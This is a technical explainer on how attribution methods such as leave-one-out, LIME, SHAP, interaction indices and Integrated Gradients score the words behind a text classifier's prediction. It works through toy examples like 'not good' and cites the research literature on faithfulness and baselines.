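# Which input words drive a text classifier's prediction: attribution methods, embedding spaces and validation

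## What does it mean for a word to drive a prediction?

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. Most classifiers learn the task from labelled examples, and the accurate ones are usually neural networks, which compute their answers in too many numerical steps for a person to follow. Word attribution methods explain a single prediction by scoring how much each input word contributed to it. Software usually shows these scores as a heatmap over the text. A rationale is a similar explanation that selects a subset of the words as the reason for the prediction, without scoring them. Both concern one input, which makes them local explanations in the terms of *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022). A global explanation describes how the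 model behaves on all or most inputs.

"Contributed" is hard to define in general, but it has an exact meaning for one simple kind of classifier. This section starts with that case because many attribution methods are designed to recover something like that meaning for models where it no longer holds.

### The linear case

A linear bag-of-words classifier ignores word order. It counts how often each word appears in the text, multiplies each count by a weight learned in training, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The total, called the logit, can take any value. The sigmoid, a fixed S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), then converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1.

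Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, use as an example a short film review whose writer finds the film hokey and second-rate but enjoys it anyway. Their classifier uses six hand-made features, whereas a pure bag-of-words model would have one for each vocabulary word. The arithmetic is the same in both cases.

| Feature | Value in the review | Weight | Value × weight |
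|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words ("great", "nice", "enjoyable") | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| "no" present | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Exclamation mark present | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |
| Bias | | | 0.1 |
| **Logit** | | | **0.83** |

The sigmoid turns 0.83 into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. The last column already explains this prediction, so no special technique is needed. Each positive word adds 2.5 to the logit in any review, regardless of the surrounding words.

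The word contributions are exact for the logit but not for the probability. Removing one positive word from the review (leaving the length term alone) lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.16, and removing a second lowers it to about 0.02. The two words have the same weight, but the first seems to be worth 0.54 and the second 0.14, only because the sigmoid flattens toward its ends. This is a good reason to explain logits, as many methods do. For example, *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) traces topic classifications back to individual words, starting from the class scores before they are converted to probabilities.

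A score also needs a class to be a score *for*. With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and its own logit, and a function called softmax turns the set of logits into probabilities that sum to 1. In a three-way example from Jurafsky and Martin, an exclamation mark has weight 3.5 for "positive", 3.1 for "negative" and −5.3 for "neutral". So it is evidence for two opposite verdicts at once, and "the exclamation mark mattered" is an incomplete statement until someone names the verdict. (Models that write text make the choice harder still. As Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, points out, each token such a model produces is an output and then becomes an input to the next step.)

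### Where the words go in a neural network

A neural classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector, called the token's static embedding, is the same in every sentence, so "bank" has one vector whether the text is about rivers or money. BERT, the neural network used as the running example in *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers.

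The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in BERT's case. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position using the vectors at the other positions. A hidden state is the vector at one position after one layer. The last layer outputs contextual embeddings, which depend on the sentence, so "bank" now has a different vector in each text. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a plot of BERT's vectors for "die" in many sentences, where the singular of "dice", the English verb and the German article form separate clusters.

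To classify a text, BERT places a special token in front of it and passes that token's final hidden state, a vector of 768 numbers, to a small classifier head. The head multiplies this vector by a set of weights for each class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The head is therefore a linear classifier like the one in the table, and its contributions are just as exact. But each contribution belongs to a coordinate of a vector that has already mixed information from the whole text, and no coordinate corresponds to a word such as "great" or "hokey". Saha and colleagues describe the same loss of readable features in the history of text systems. Older systems used features that people had chosen and could read, such as words, phrases and counts, but the dimensions of the newer dense vectors have no such ready meaning.

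### "Not good"

The mixing is there for a reason: words change each other's effect. Negation is the standard case. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a handwritten rule that counts "love" as a sign of a positive text unless "don't" comes before it. A very small model with the same behaviour is

f = 2g − 0.5n − 3gn,

where g is 1 if the text contains "good" and 0 otherwise, n is 1 if it contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and f is the logit for "positive". It has only four possible outputs.

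| Text contains | g | n | f | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "good" | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| "not" | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| "not" and "good" | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

No linear model with one weight per word can produce this table. The first three rows require weights of 2 for "good" and −0.5 for "not", which add up to 1.5, but the classifier outputs −1.5 when both words are present. Adding "good" raises the output by 2 when it stands alone and lowers it by 1 when "not" is already there.

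In the score of −1.5, the term 2g comes from "good" and −0.5n comes from "not", but −3gn depends on both words. A designer could make the attribution exact again by treating the pair "not good" as a separate feature with weight −3, and builders of older classifiers often added such pairs by hand. However, this gives the contribution of the pair, and a person looking at a heatmap wants to know the contribution of each word.

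This difficulty extends beyond the toy model. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) examined when the scores from five attribution methods correctly predict the effect of removing any group of features. They proved that this happens only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, and that all five methods then give identical scores. One score per feature is not enough to record interactions between features. In the toy model, two scores would have to account for three removals ("good", "not", or both), but because the words interact, the effect of removing both is not the sum of the effects of removing each.

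How much this matters depends on the classifier. When Ancona and colleagues tested a very shallow network on film reviews, the five methods gave the same scores, and those scores predicted the effect of almost every removal they tried. This suggests that each word's contribution in that network barely depended on the words around it. On deeper and more complex networks, the methods gave different scores.

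### Sensitivity, absence and shares

The question "how much did this word matter?" can mean at least three things, and attribution methods differ in which one they measure.

The question can be about sensitivity, meaning how far the output would move if the input changed very slightly. The gradient, or slope, measures this. In a linear model the slope is the feature's weight, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as a measure of how important the feature is to the decision. That description can mislead for a particular text. In the film review, the exclamation mark feature has a weight of 2.0 but contributes nothing because the review has no exclamation mark, while length has a weight of only 0.7 and contributes 2.93. Ancona and colleagues give an example in which capital after ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, and someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into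 the second. An extra dollar would add $10 if put into the second investment and only $1.05 if put into the first, yet the first supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000. The slopes are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, but explaining the existing total requires multiplying each slope by the amount invested. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same pattern in a trained network, where plain gradients gave the linear inputs a score of about one on every example, however much or little the input added to that prediction. A word cannot change slightly, so for text the small change is made to the word's embedding.

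We can also ask what the output would have been without the word. In the toy model this is easy to answer, because setting n to 0 turns −1.5 into 2. Real networks are harder because, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) observes, most models need a value for every feature before they can predict anything, so the analyst has to choose a way to withhold one. For text, the analyst can delete the word, replace it with a neutral mask token, or replace its embedding with zeros. Any such change to the input is called a perturbation, and the input that stands for missing information is called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several common baselines, including the all-zeros vector, the average of the data, random draws from the training set and, for a sentence, a paraphrase. They conclude that every attribution method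 makes assumptions, and that a heatmap means little unless its author reports them.

Sensitivity and absence can give different answers. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) has a one-input example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the input is irrelevant by sensitivity, but setting x to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0.

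The remaining question is how to divide the whole output among the words. The scores must then satisfy completeness, which means that they sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. For "not good", with the empty text as baseline, the two scores must sum to −1.5 − 0 = −1.5. Infinitely many pairs of numbers have that sum, so a method also needs a rule for splitting the −3 between the words. Removal effects don't provide one, because removing either word eliminates the −3, so adding the two effects counts it twice.

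Even the total to be divided among the inputs depends on what the output is compared with. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) considers an output built from sin(X₁) and cos(X₂) at the point where both inputs are zero. The slope is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, but sin(0) = 0 and cos(0) = 1, so X₂ supplies the entire output. That is a fair reading if the output is considered without a baseline. If the baseline is an input of zeros, a very common choice, the input and the baseline are the same point, so there is no difference to divide.

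In a pure bag-of-words model, these questions have nearly the same answer. With the empty text as baseline, removing a word changes the logit by exactly that word's share, and the slope differs from the share only by a factor of the word's count, which is usually 1 in a short text. Attribution methods don't always agree this closely, so the linear case can mislead us into treating importance as a single quantity that any sensible method will find. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

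### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards for judging an explanation, such as a heatmap, that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. For an attribution, this means how accurately it shows what the output depends on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

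The film review shows that the words driving a prediction can differ from the words a reader would count as evidence. Its three pronouns ("I", "me" and "you") add 1.5 to the logit, more than the word "no" subtracts. Few readers would take "me" as evidence that somebody liked a film, so a heatmap that left the pronouns blank would look more sensible than one that highlighted them. But it would omit words that affect this classifier's prediction.

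Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations, which are patterns that happened to accompany a label in the training data without being evidence for it.

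A heatmap can help people make better decisions without being accurate about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the heatmaps that highlight content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would misrepresent which words the model had used.

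They conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human ratings of the explanation nor human labels for the right answer. Labels are excluded because an attribution describes the model, not the world. If the reviewer in fact hated the film, the 0.70 would be a mistake, but the table explaining it would be the same. Similarly, the 1.5 for pronouns means that this classifier uses pronouns, and is no evidence that people who write "I" enjoy films more. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading such scores as causal effects in the world, which would require further assumptions about how the data came about. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), attribution methods estimate either local sensitivity or a contribution relative to a baseline or a set of perturbations that the analyst chose.

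An odd-looking heatmap may therefore correctly show that the model relies on an irrelevant word, or the attribution method may have failed. Ancona and colleagues call this ambiguity the main obstacle to evaluating attributions, and add that judging by eye favours whichever method best matches the viewer's expectations.

Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation and loses information by definition, so there will always be some input where it doesn't match the model's reasoning. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Heatmaps rely on what they call the linearity assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently. The phrase "not good" violates this assumption because "not" changes what "good" contributes.

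Their definition also doesn't specify how to test for faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that most definitions of faithfulness are informal and proposes two conditions to replace them. The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the changes must be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. These conditions are more definite, but they make faithfulness depend on which changes someone chose to list. The choice of test also matters, because published criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds.

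## What is learned by removing or replacing words?

The simplest attribution method is to delete one word, run the classifier again and record how much the output changes. Doing this for each word in turn gives leave-one-out scores. A 200-word review takes 201 runs, including one on the full text. The analyst doesn't need access to the model's internals.

In the toy model, the logit for "not good" is −1.5. Deleting "good" raises it to −0.5, so "good" scores −1. Deleting "not" raises it to 2, so "not" scores −3.5. The scores sum to −4.5, three times the actual logit, because they count the −3 from the interaction between the two words twice.

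Redundant words cause the opposite problem. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "great" or "superb" and 0 otherwise. If a review contains both, deleting either one leaves the output at 1, so both words score zero even though the prediction depends only on them. The analyst has to delete both at once to see their effect.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one text

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, deletes many words at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier by imitating it near one input with a surrogate model simple enough to read. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the steps of the standard software for text:

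1. **Delete words.** If the text has d distinct words, LIME picks a random number s from 1 to d and deletes s randomly chosen words, including every repetition of each. By default it makes 5,000 such samples.
2. **Query the model.** The classifier processes each shortened text, and LIME records the probability of the class under study.
3. **Weight by closeness.** Each sample gets the weight exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²), where ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default. A sample that lacks a tenth of the words has a weight of 0.98, one that lacks half has 0.50, and one that lacks nine tenths has 0.02.
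4. **Fit the surrogate.** LIME fits a linear model with one input per word (1 if present, 0 if deleted), choosing the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error. These coefficients are the attribution.

Ribeiro and colleagues limit the explanation to K words to keep it short. They select the words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit those words' coefficients.

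For the toy model, if all four possible texts are weighted equally, the best linear fit has a constant of 0.75 and coefficients of 0.5 for "good" and −2 for "not", and it is off by 0.75 on every text. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the samples and showing the user the result.

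LIME's best-known text example is a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but for one post LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. This finding fits the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

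### What the analysis of LIME proves

Most explanations lack the independent check that the newsgroup example had, so Mardaoui and Garreau asked whether LIME gives sensible answers for models that are already understood. They studied classifiers whose inputs are TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the text but rare in the wider collection. They left out LIME's step of selecting K words.

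They proved that, for any such model with bounded outputs, the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows. The guarantee is weak for long texts because the number of samples the proof requires grows with up to the ninth power of the number of distinct words. They also showed that LIME's explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of its trees' explanations.

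The coefficients can be calculated for simple models. If the model only checks whether one word is present, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and every other word gets 0. If it checks whether several words are all present, those words get large coefficients and the rest get values near zero. For a linear model, a word's coefficient is about 1.36 times its weight in the model times its TF-IDF value, which equals "value × weight" up to a constant. The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth, but experiments with the default bandwidth matched it closely.

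These results show that LIME passes some basic tests, but not that it is accurate for a neural network. The analysis also showed that the sign of a word's coefficient can depend on the bandwidth. In one example, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. With a large bandwidth, a word's coefficient roughly measures how the average output over samples that keep the word differs from the typical average for other words. Since the samples lack about half the words on average, the coefficient can reflect the classifier's behavior on heavily cut texts more than on the text as written.

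### Shapley values

LIME's designers chose its weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead started from properties that the scores should have. Their method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide a group's gains among its members.

Let v(S) be the model's output when only the words in the set S are present, and let M be the number of words. The Shapley value of word i is

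φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i in a random order. The second is the change when word i joins those words. The formula therefore gives the average change from adding word i, over all orders in which the words can be added one at a time to an empty text. "Not good" has only two such orders, which are separate from the order of the words in the sentence.

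| Order of adding the words | Change when "good" arrives | Change when "not" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | +2 | −3.5 |
| "not", then "good" | −1 | −0.5 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | **+0.5** | **−2** |

Leave-one-out uses only the change from adding a word last, which is −1 for "good" and −3.5 for "not". The Shapley value of "good" is positive because it also includes the +2 that "good" adds to an empty text.

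Both answers are correct for their own question. Someone editing the text needs the −1, because deleting "good" would raise the output. Someone dividing up the total of −1.5 needs scores that add up to it, as 0.5 and −2 do. However, the +0.5 does not mean that deleting "good" would lower the output.

Shapley's theorem is the main argument for this particular division. As Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, state it, only the Shapley value satisfies four axioms:

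- **Efficiency:** the scores satisfy completeness, with the empty text as the baseline.
- **Symmetry:** two words that have the same effect in every context get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a word that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of requirements. One is consistency, which means that a word's score must not fall if the model changes so that the word adds at least as much as before in every context.

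In the toy model, the axioms split the −3 equally, so "good" gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and "not" gets −0.5 − 1.5 = −2. The equal split is a fairness convention and doesn't reflect anything inside the classifier. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. Shapley values are the only ones that satisfy the axioms, but that doesn't guarantee they are useful for purposes the axioms leave out.

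### The cost in model calls

The exact formula needs the output for every subset of the words, which means 2^M model calls. For 30 tokens this is already more than a billion. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose estimator from Lundberg and Lee, avoids most of these calls by turning the problem into a regression like LIME's. They proved that a linear surrogate has exactly the Shapley values as its coefficients if a subset with s of the M words gets the weight

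(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the surrogate has to match both exactly. In the toy model this fixes the constant at 0 and the sum of the coefficients at −1.5. The best remaining fit to the two one-word texts is 0.5 and −2, with an error of 1.5 on each.

In practice, the software fits this regression to a sample of subsets. The SHAP library's default is 2,048 samples plus two per feature, or 2,448 for a 200-token review. Because the sample is random, two runs on the same text can rank the words differently. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, found that repeated runs agreed better when the features were whole sentences instead of words. A ten-sentence review has only 1,024 subsets of sentences, so the values can be computed exactly, but they don't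 show which word in a sentence mattered.

A common way to get more from each model call is to pair every sampled subset of words with its complement, the words it leaves out. Fumagalli and colleagues explain that this works because Shapley values depend only on the differences between the model's outputs for complementary subsets. In the toy model, the output for the full text minus the output for the empty text is −1.5, which is the sum of the two Shapley values. The output for "good" alone minus the output for "not" alone is 2.5, which is the Shapley value of "good" minus that of "not", so these two differences determine both values.

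Fumagalli and colleagues built an estimator, OddSHAP, on this result. For a 14-feature input to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they allowed 1,440 of the 16,384 possible model calls. The mean squared error was 0.00062 for averaging over random orders, 0.000077 for an improved version of Kernel SHAP and 0.000046 for OddSHAP. Another recent estimator, RegressionMSR, did slightly better on this task (0.000031), though OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight tasks. These errors measure the distance from the exact Shapley values, not whether the Shapley value was the right quantity to compute.

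### Scores for pairs and larger groups

A method can also give an interaction its own score. For two words i and j and a set T of other words, the interaction is

v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

For "not good", this value is −1.5 − 2 + 0.5 + 0 = −3. In longer texts the value depends on T, so an interaction index averages it over all choices of T. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes two common versions of the index, which differ in how much weight they give to sets of different sizes.

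In the toy model, the pair's interaction of −3 and the words' separate effects of 2 and −0.5 together reproduce all four outputs, which the two Shapley values alone cannot do. A negative interaction can mean that one word reverses the other's meaning, or that the two words duplicate each other. "Great" and "superb" in the redundant example duplicate each other, and their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

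*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word one score marked both "never" and "fails" as positive. Neither word seems positive on its own, but masking only "never" changed the classifier's prediction from positive to negative. The SPEX method attributed the effect to the pair.

Listing every group of words quickly becomes impossible. A 300-word review has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples, and earlier interaction methods handled only about 20 features. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few groups matter. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over noisy channels. The pattern of changes in the output identifies the influential groups, so SPEX doesn't have to search through all of them. It still needs about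 20,000 model calls for 100 features.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of calls to about a tenth by using another regularity. When a group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too, as "good" and "not" each do in the toy model. Decision trees learn this structure well, so ProxySPEX trains a set of them to predict the model's output from the list of masked words, then computes the interactions from the trees.

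ProxySPEX was tested on film reviews of 256 to 512 words. The budgets ranged from about 4,000 model calls for the shortest reviews to about 37,000 for the longest, so whether the method is practical depends on the available compute. With more calls, ProxySPEX kept getting better at predicting the output for new masks, while a surrogate with one coefficient per word levelled off. This suggests that interactions between words matter for this classifier, unlike the very shallow network in which Ancona and colleagues found almost none.

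An explanation computed from trees also contains the trees' errors. Thies and colleagues estimate these errors from the sampled outputs and correct for them, but the correction is noisy. It helped for single words, and for pairs in short inputs, but could make scores for larger groups worse. They recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, so for a full review the user normally has to rely on the trees without the correction.

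For long texts, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) proposes analysing only the informative words and leaving the rest, such as stop words, in place. This is a cruder way to reduce computation, and it is risky if the list of stop words includes "not". *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for text classifiers, offers interaction scores alongside LIME and SHAP.

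### What takes the place of a missing word

The results of all these methods depend on how the analyst represents an absent word. The table shows what a classifier might receive in place of "The film was not good" when "not" is absent.

| Treatment of "not" | Possible input |
|---|---|
| Delete it | The film was good |
| Put a mask token in its place | The film was ___ good |
| Replace it with a random word | The film was Tuesday good |
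| Replace it with a word that fits | The film was very good |
| Generate a similar text | The movie was quite good |

Deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence, but deleting "good" would leave "The film was not". Deletion also shifts the positions of the later words. A mask token keeps the positions, but not every model has one. Zafar and colleagues used the unknown-word token. With sampled replacements, the analyst averages the output over many substitutes, and so compares "not" with words that might have stood in its place rather than with a blank.

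*Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) gives three objections to dropping words at random. Words depend on each other, so the remaining fragments are often meaningless. A classifier may behave differently on such fragments than on real text, which also affects tests that judge attributions by deleting words. Short texts also provide too few samples, since a five-word text has only 32 subsets of words.

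Their alternative, XPROA, generates whole sentences. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a text into a vector and reconstruct the text from it. The space of these vectors is the latent space, and nearby points in it should decode to similar texts. XPROA starts from real texts close to the original that get the opposite label. It moves in small steps between pairs of these texts, then from the resulting points toward the original, decoding new sentences along the way. After several rounds, it keeps the closest sentences with each label and fits a surrogate to them.

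The samples are more natural, but the explanation depends on a second neural network that is as opaque as the classifier. Cai and colleagues found that XPROA's results relied strongly on the choice of generator. They therefore also built XPROB, which edits sentences using the probabilities of short word sequences, and report competitive results without a neural generator. In both versions, a generated sentence can differ from the original in several words at once, so the surrogate has to identify which difference changed the label.

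### Should the replacements fit the remaining words?

The choice between "Tuesday good" and "very good" is part of a wider dispute about how Shapley values should fill in absent features. Interventional Shapley values fill them in without regard to the features that remain, while observational ones use what is likely given those features. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two agree only when the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not.

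Suppose one text in ten contains both "Hong" and "Kong", and the rest contain neither. A classifier outputs 4 if "Kong" is present and 0 otherwise, and ignores "Hong". With no words known, the expected output is 0.4, so the attributions for a text that contains both words must sum to 4 − 0.4 = 3.6. Interventional values assign all 3.6 to "Kong". Observational values assign 1.8 to each word, because the presence of "Hong" implies that "Kong" is present too.

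Observational values can give credit to a word the model ignores, and critics object that such a word should get zero. Other critics object that interventional values test the model on impossible inputs, such as "Hong" without "Kong". Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose, since interventional values describe the model and observational values describe relationships in the data.

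They support this with two experiments outside text. In the first, a model predicted whether loan applicants would default, and they set each applicant's most important features to the average one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. This is expected, because the test and interventional values both change features without adjusting the others. In the second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40, because the fitted model had picked single genes out of correlated groups and ignored the rest. But Chen and colleagues note that a different kind of regression can spread its weights over correlated genes, so that the model itself divides the credit among them.

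Their argument supports using interventional values to find which words a classifier uses, although computing them involves unnatural inputs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with observational expectations, but their general-purpose estimators assume that the features are independent, so in practice they compute interventional values.

### Explainers trained to produce masks

LIME and SHAP compute a new explanation from scratch for every text. A trained explainer is a second neural network that does most of its computation in advance, by learning from many examples which parts of an input to hide. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea from image classification to tokens in *What You Read is What You Classify*.

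Their explainer outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each token and class, and multiplies the token's embedding by that number. This shrinks the vector without changing its direction, so a token can be partly hidden, which is impossible with a mask token. The classifier stays fixed while the explainer learns to minimise the sum of four penalties:

- A classification penalty is high if the classifier gets the masked input wrong.
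- An entropy penalty is high if the classifier is still confident when the mask is inverted, so that it receives mainly the supposedly unimportant tokens.
- An area penalty discourages masks that reveal too much or too little.
- A smoothness penalty discourages large differences between neighbouring tokens.

The experiment's classifier assigned each DNA sequence, about 250 tokens long, to one of 4 superkingdoms, one of 55 phyla and one of 1,878 genera. The table gives its accuracy, averaged so that every class counts equally.

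| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 97.4% | 71.7% |
| Masked sequence | 98.4% | 95.5% | 69.9% |
| Mask values rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 52.6% | 40.9% |
| Inverted mask | 46.7% | 28.2% | 5.7% |

Inverting the masks lowered accuracy, which shows that the explainer found informative regions. The high accuracy with ordinary masks is weaker evidence, because the average mask value was 0.73, so the classifier still received most of the signal. Rounding the mask values removed about a third of the tokens completely, and accuracy fell sharply. Either those tokens mattered despite their low mask values, or removing tokens completely disturbs the classifier in other ways.

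The explainer was much faster than LIME. LIME took 26 seconds per sequence for each of the three classification levels, or about a month per level for the 103,638 test sequences. The explainer took under 16 hours to train and 20 minutes to produce all the masks.

Berman and colleagues also see it as an advantage that their masks form a few long stretches, while LIME highlights scattered tokens. But the smoothness penalty rewards long stretches whether or not the classifier relies on them. The researchers leave ordinary text to future work, though they expect the method to extend to it easily. In such text, the words that matter can be far apart, like "not" and "good" in "I would not call this film good".

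## What do gradients with respect to word embeddings measure?

Removal methods need many model runs because each run yields only one output. An analyst with access to the network's internals can also compute the gradient, which contains one slope for each input number. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes all these slopes in a single pass from the output back to the input. A 200-word review therefore takes one forward and one backward pass instead of 201 runs.

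Gradient methods for text measure the slope of the model's output with respect to word embeddings, because words themselves are discrete. The model receives "good" as an index in its vocabulary. The next index may belong to any other word, and there are no words in between. The static embedding of "good" is a list of numbers that can change by any amount, so the output can have a slope with respect to each number. In BERT-base this gives 768 slopes for every token, which the analyst has to combine into one score.

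### From a vector of slopes to one score

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. It is the fastest rate at which the output could rise as the token's embedding moves. It is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a word that supports the class from one that counts against it.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching coordinate of the embedding and adds up the products. The sum is a signed estimate of how far the output would fall if the embedding shrank to the zero vector, assuming the slopes stayed the same all the way. The zero vector is therefore the method's baseline, although it doesn't appear in the formula.

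The two scores can disagree. Suppose a token has the two-number embedding (3, −1) and the slopes (0.2, 0.6). The norm is 0.63, but gradient times input is 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.6 = 0. Shrinking the embedding slightly would leave the output unchanged, but replacing the token with one whose embedding is (3, 1) would raise the output by about 1.2.

### Saturation

Both scores fail where the output is flat. The earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), equals min(x, 1), so its gradient at x = 2 is 0. The gradient norm and gradient times input are therefore both 0, although x produced the entire output.

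Redundant words have the same effect. The earlier "great" or "superb" classifier behaves like min(g + s, 1), where g and s are each 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is absent. When both words are present, the sum is 2 and the function is flat, so both words score zero, as they do under leave-one-out.

### Integrated Gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proposes a remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), which averages the slopes from the baseline to the input. For min(x, 1), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives 1, the full output.

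For an input x with many coordinates and a baseline x′, the score of coordinate i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope along that line. For text, a token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding coordinates.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. At any point on the line, the rate at which F changes with α is the sum, over all coordinates, of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the slope for that coordinate. Integrating from 0 to 1 turns the rate of change into F(x) − F(x′) and turns each term of the sum into IGᵢ, so the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). For "great" and "superb" with an empty baseline, the slopes are 1 until α = 0.5 and 0 afterwards, which gives each word 0.5. (The argument needs an output without jumps along the line, which mixture-of-experts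 models don't guarantee because they switch between sub-networks. A further extension divides the similarity of two texts among pairs of their words.)

In practice, software evaluates the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages the results. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, five points give a score of 0.8 and 25 points give 0.96. According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the sum and add points if it is too far off.

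A more accurate sum doesn't necessarily rank the words better. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, raised the number of points from 50 to 250 for a BERT sentiment classifier. The gap between the sum and the correct total fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness rose only slightly, from 0.345 to 0.352. Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the highest-scoring 20% of the words are removed.

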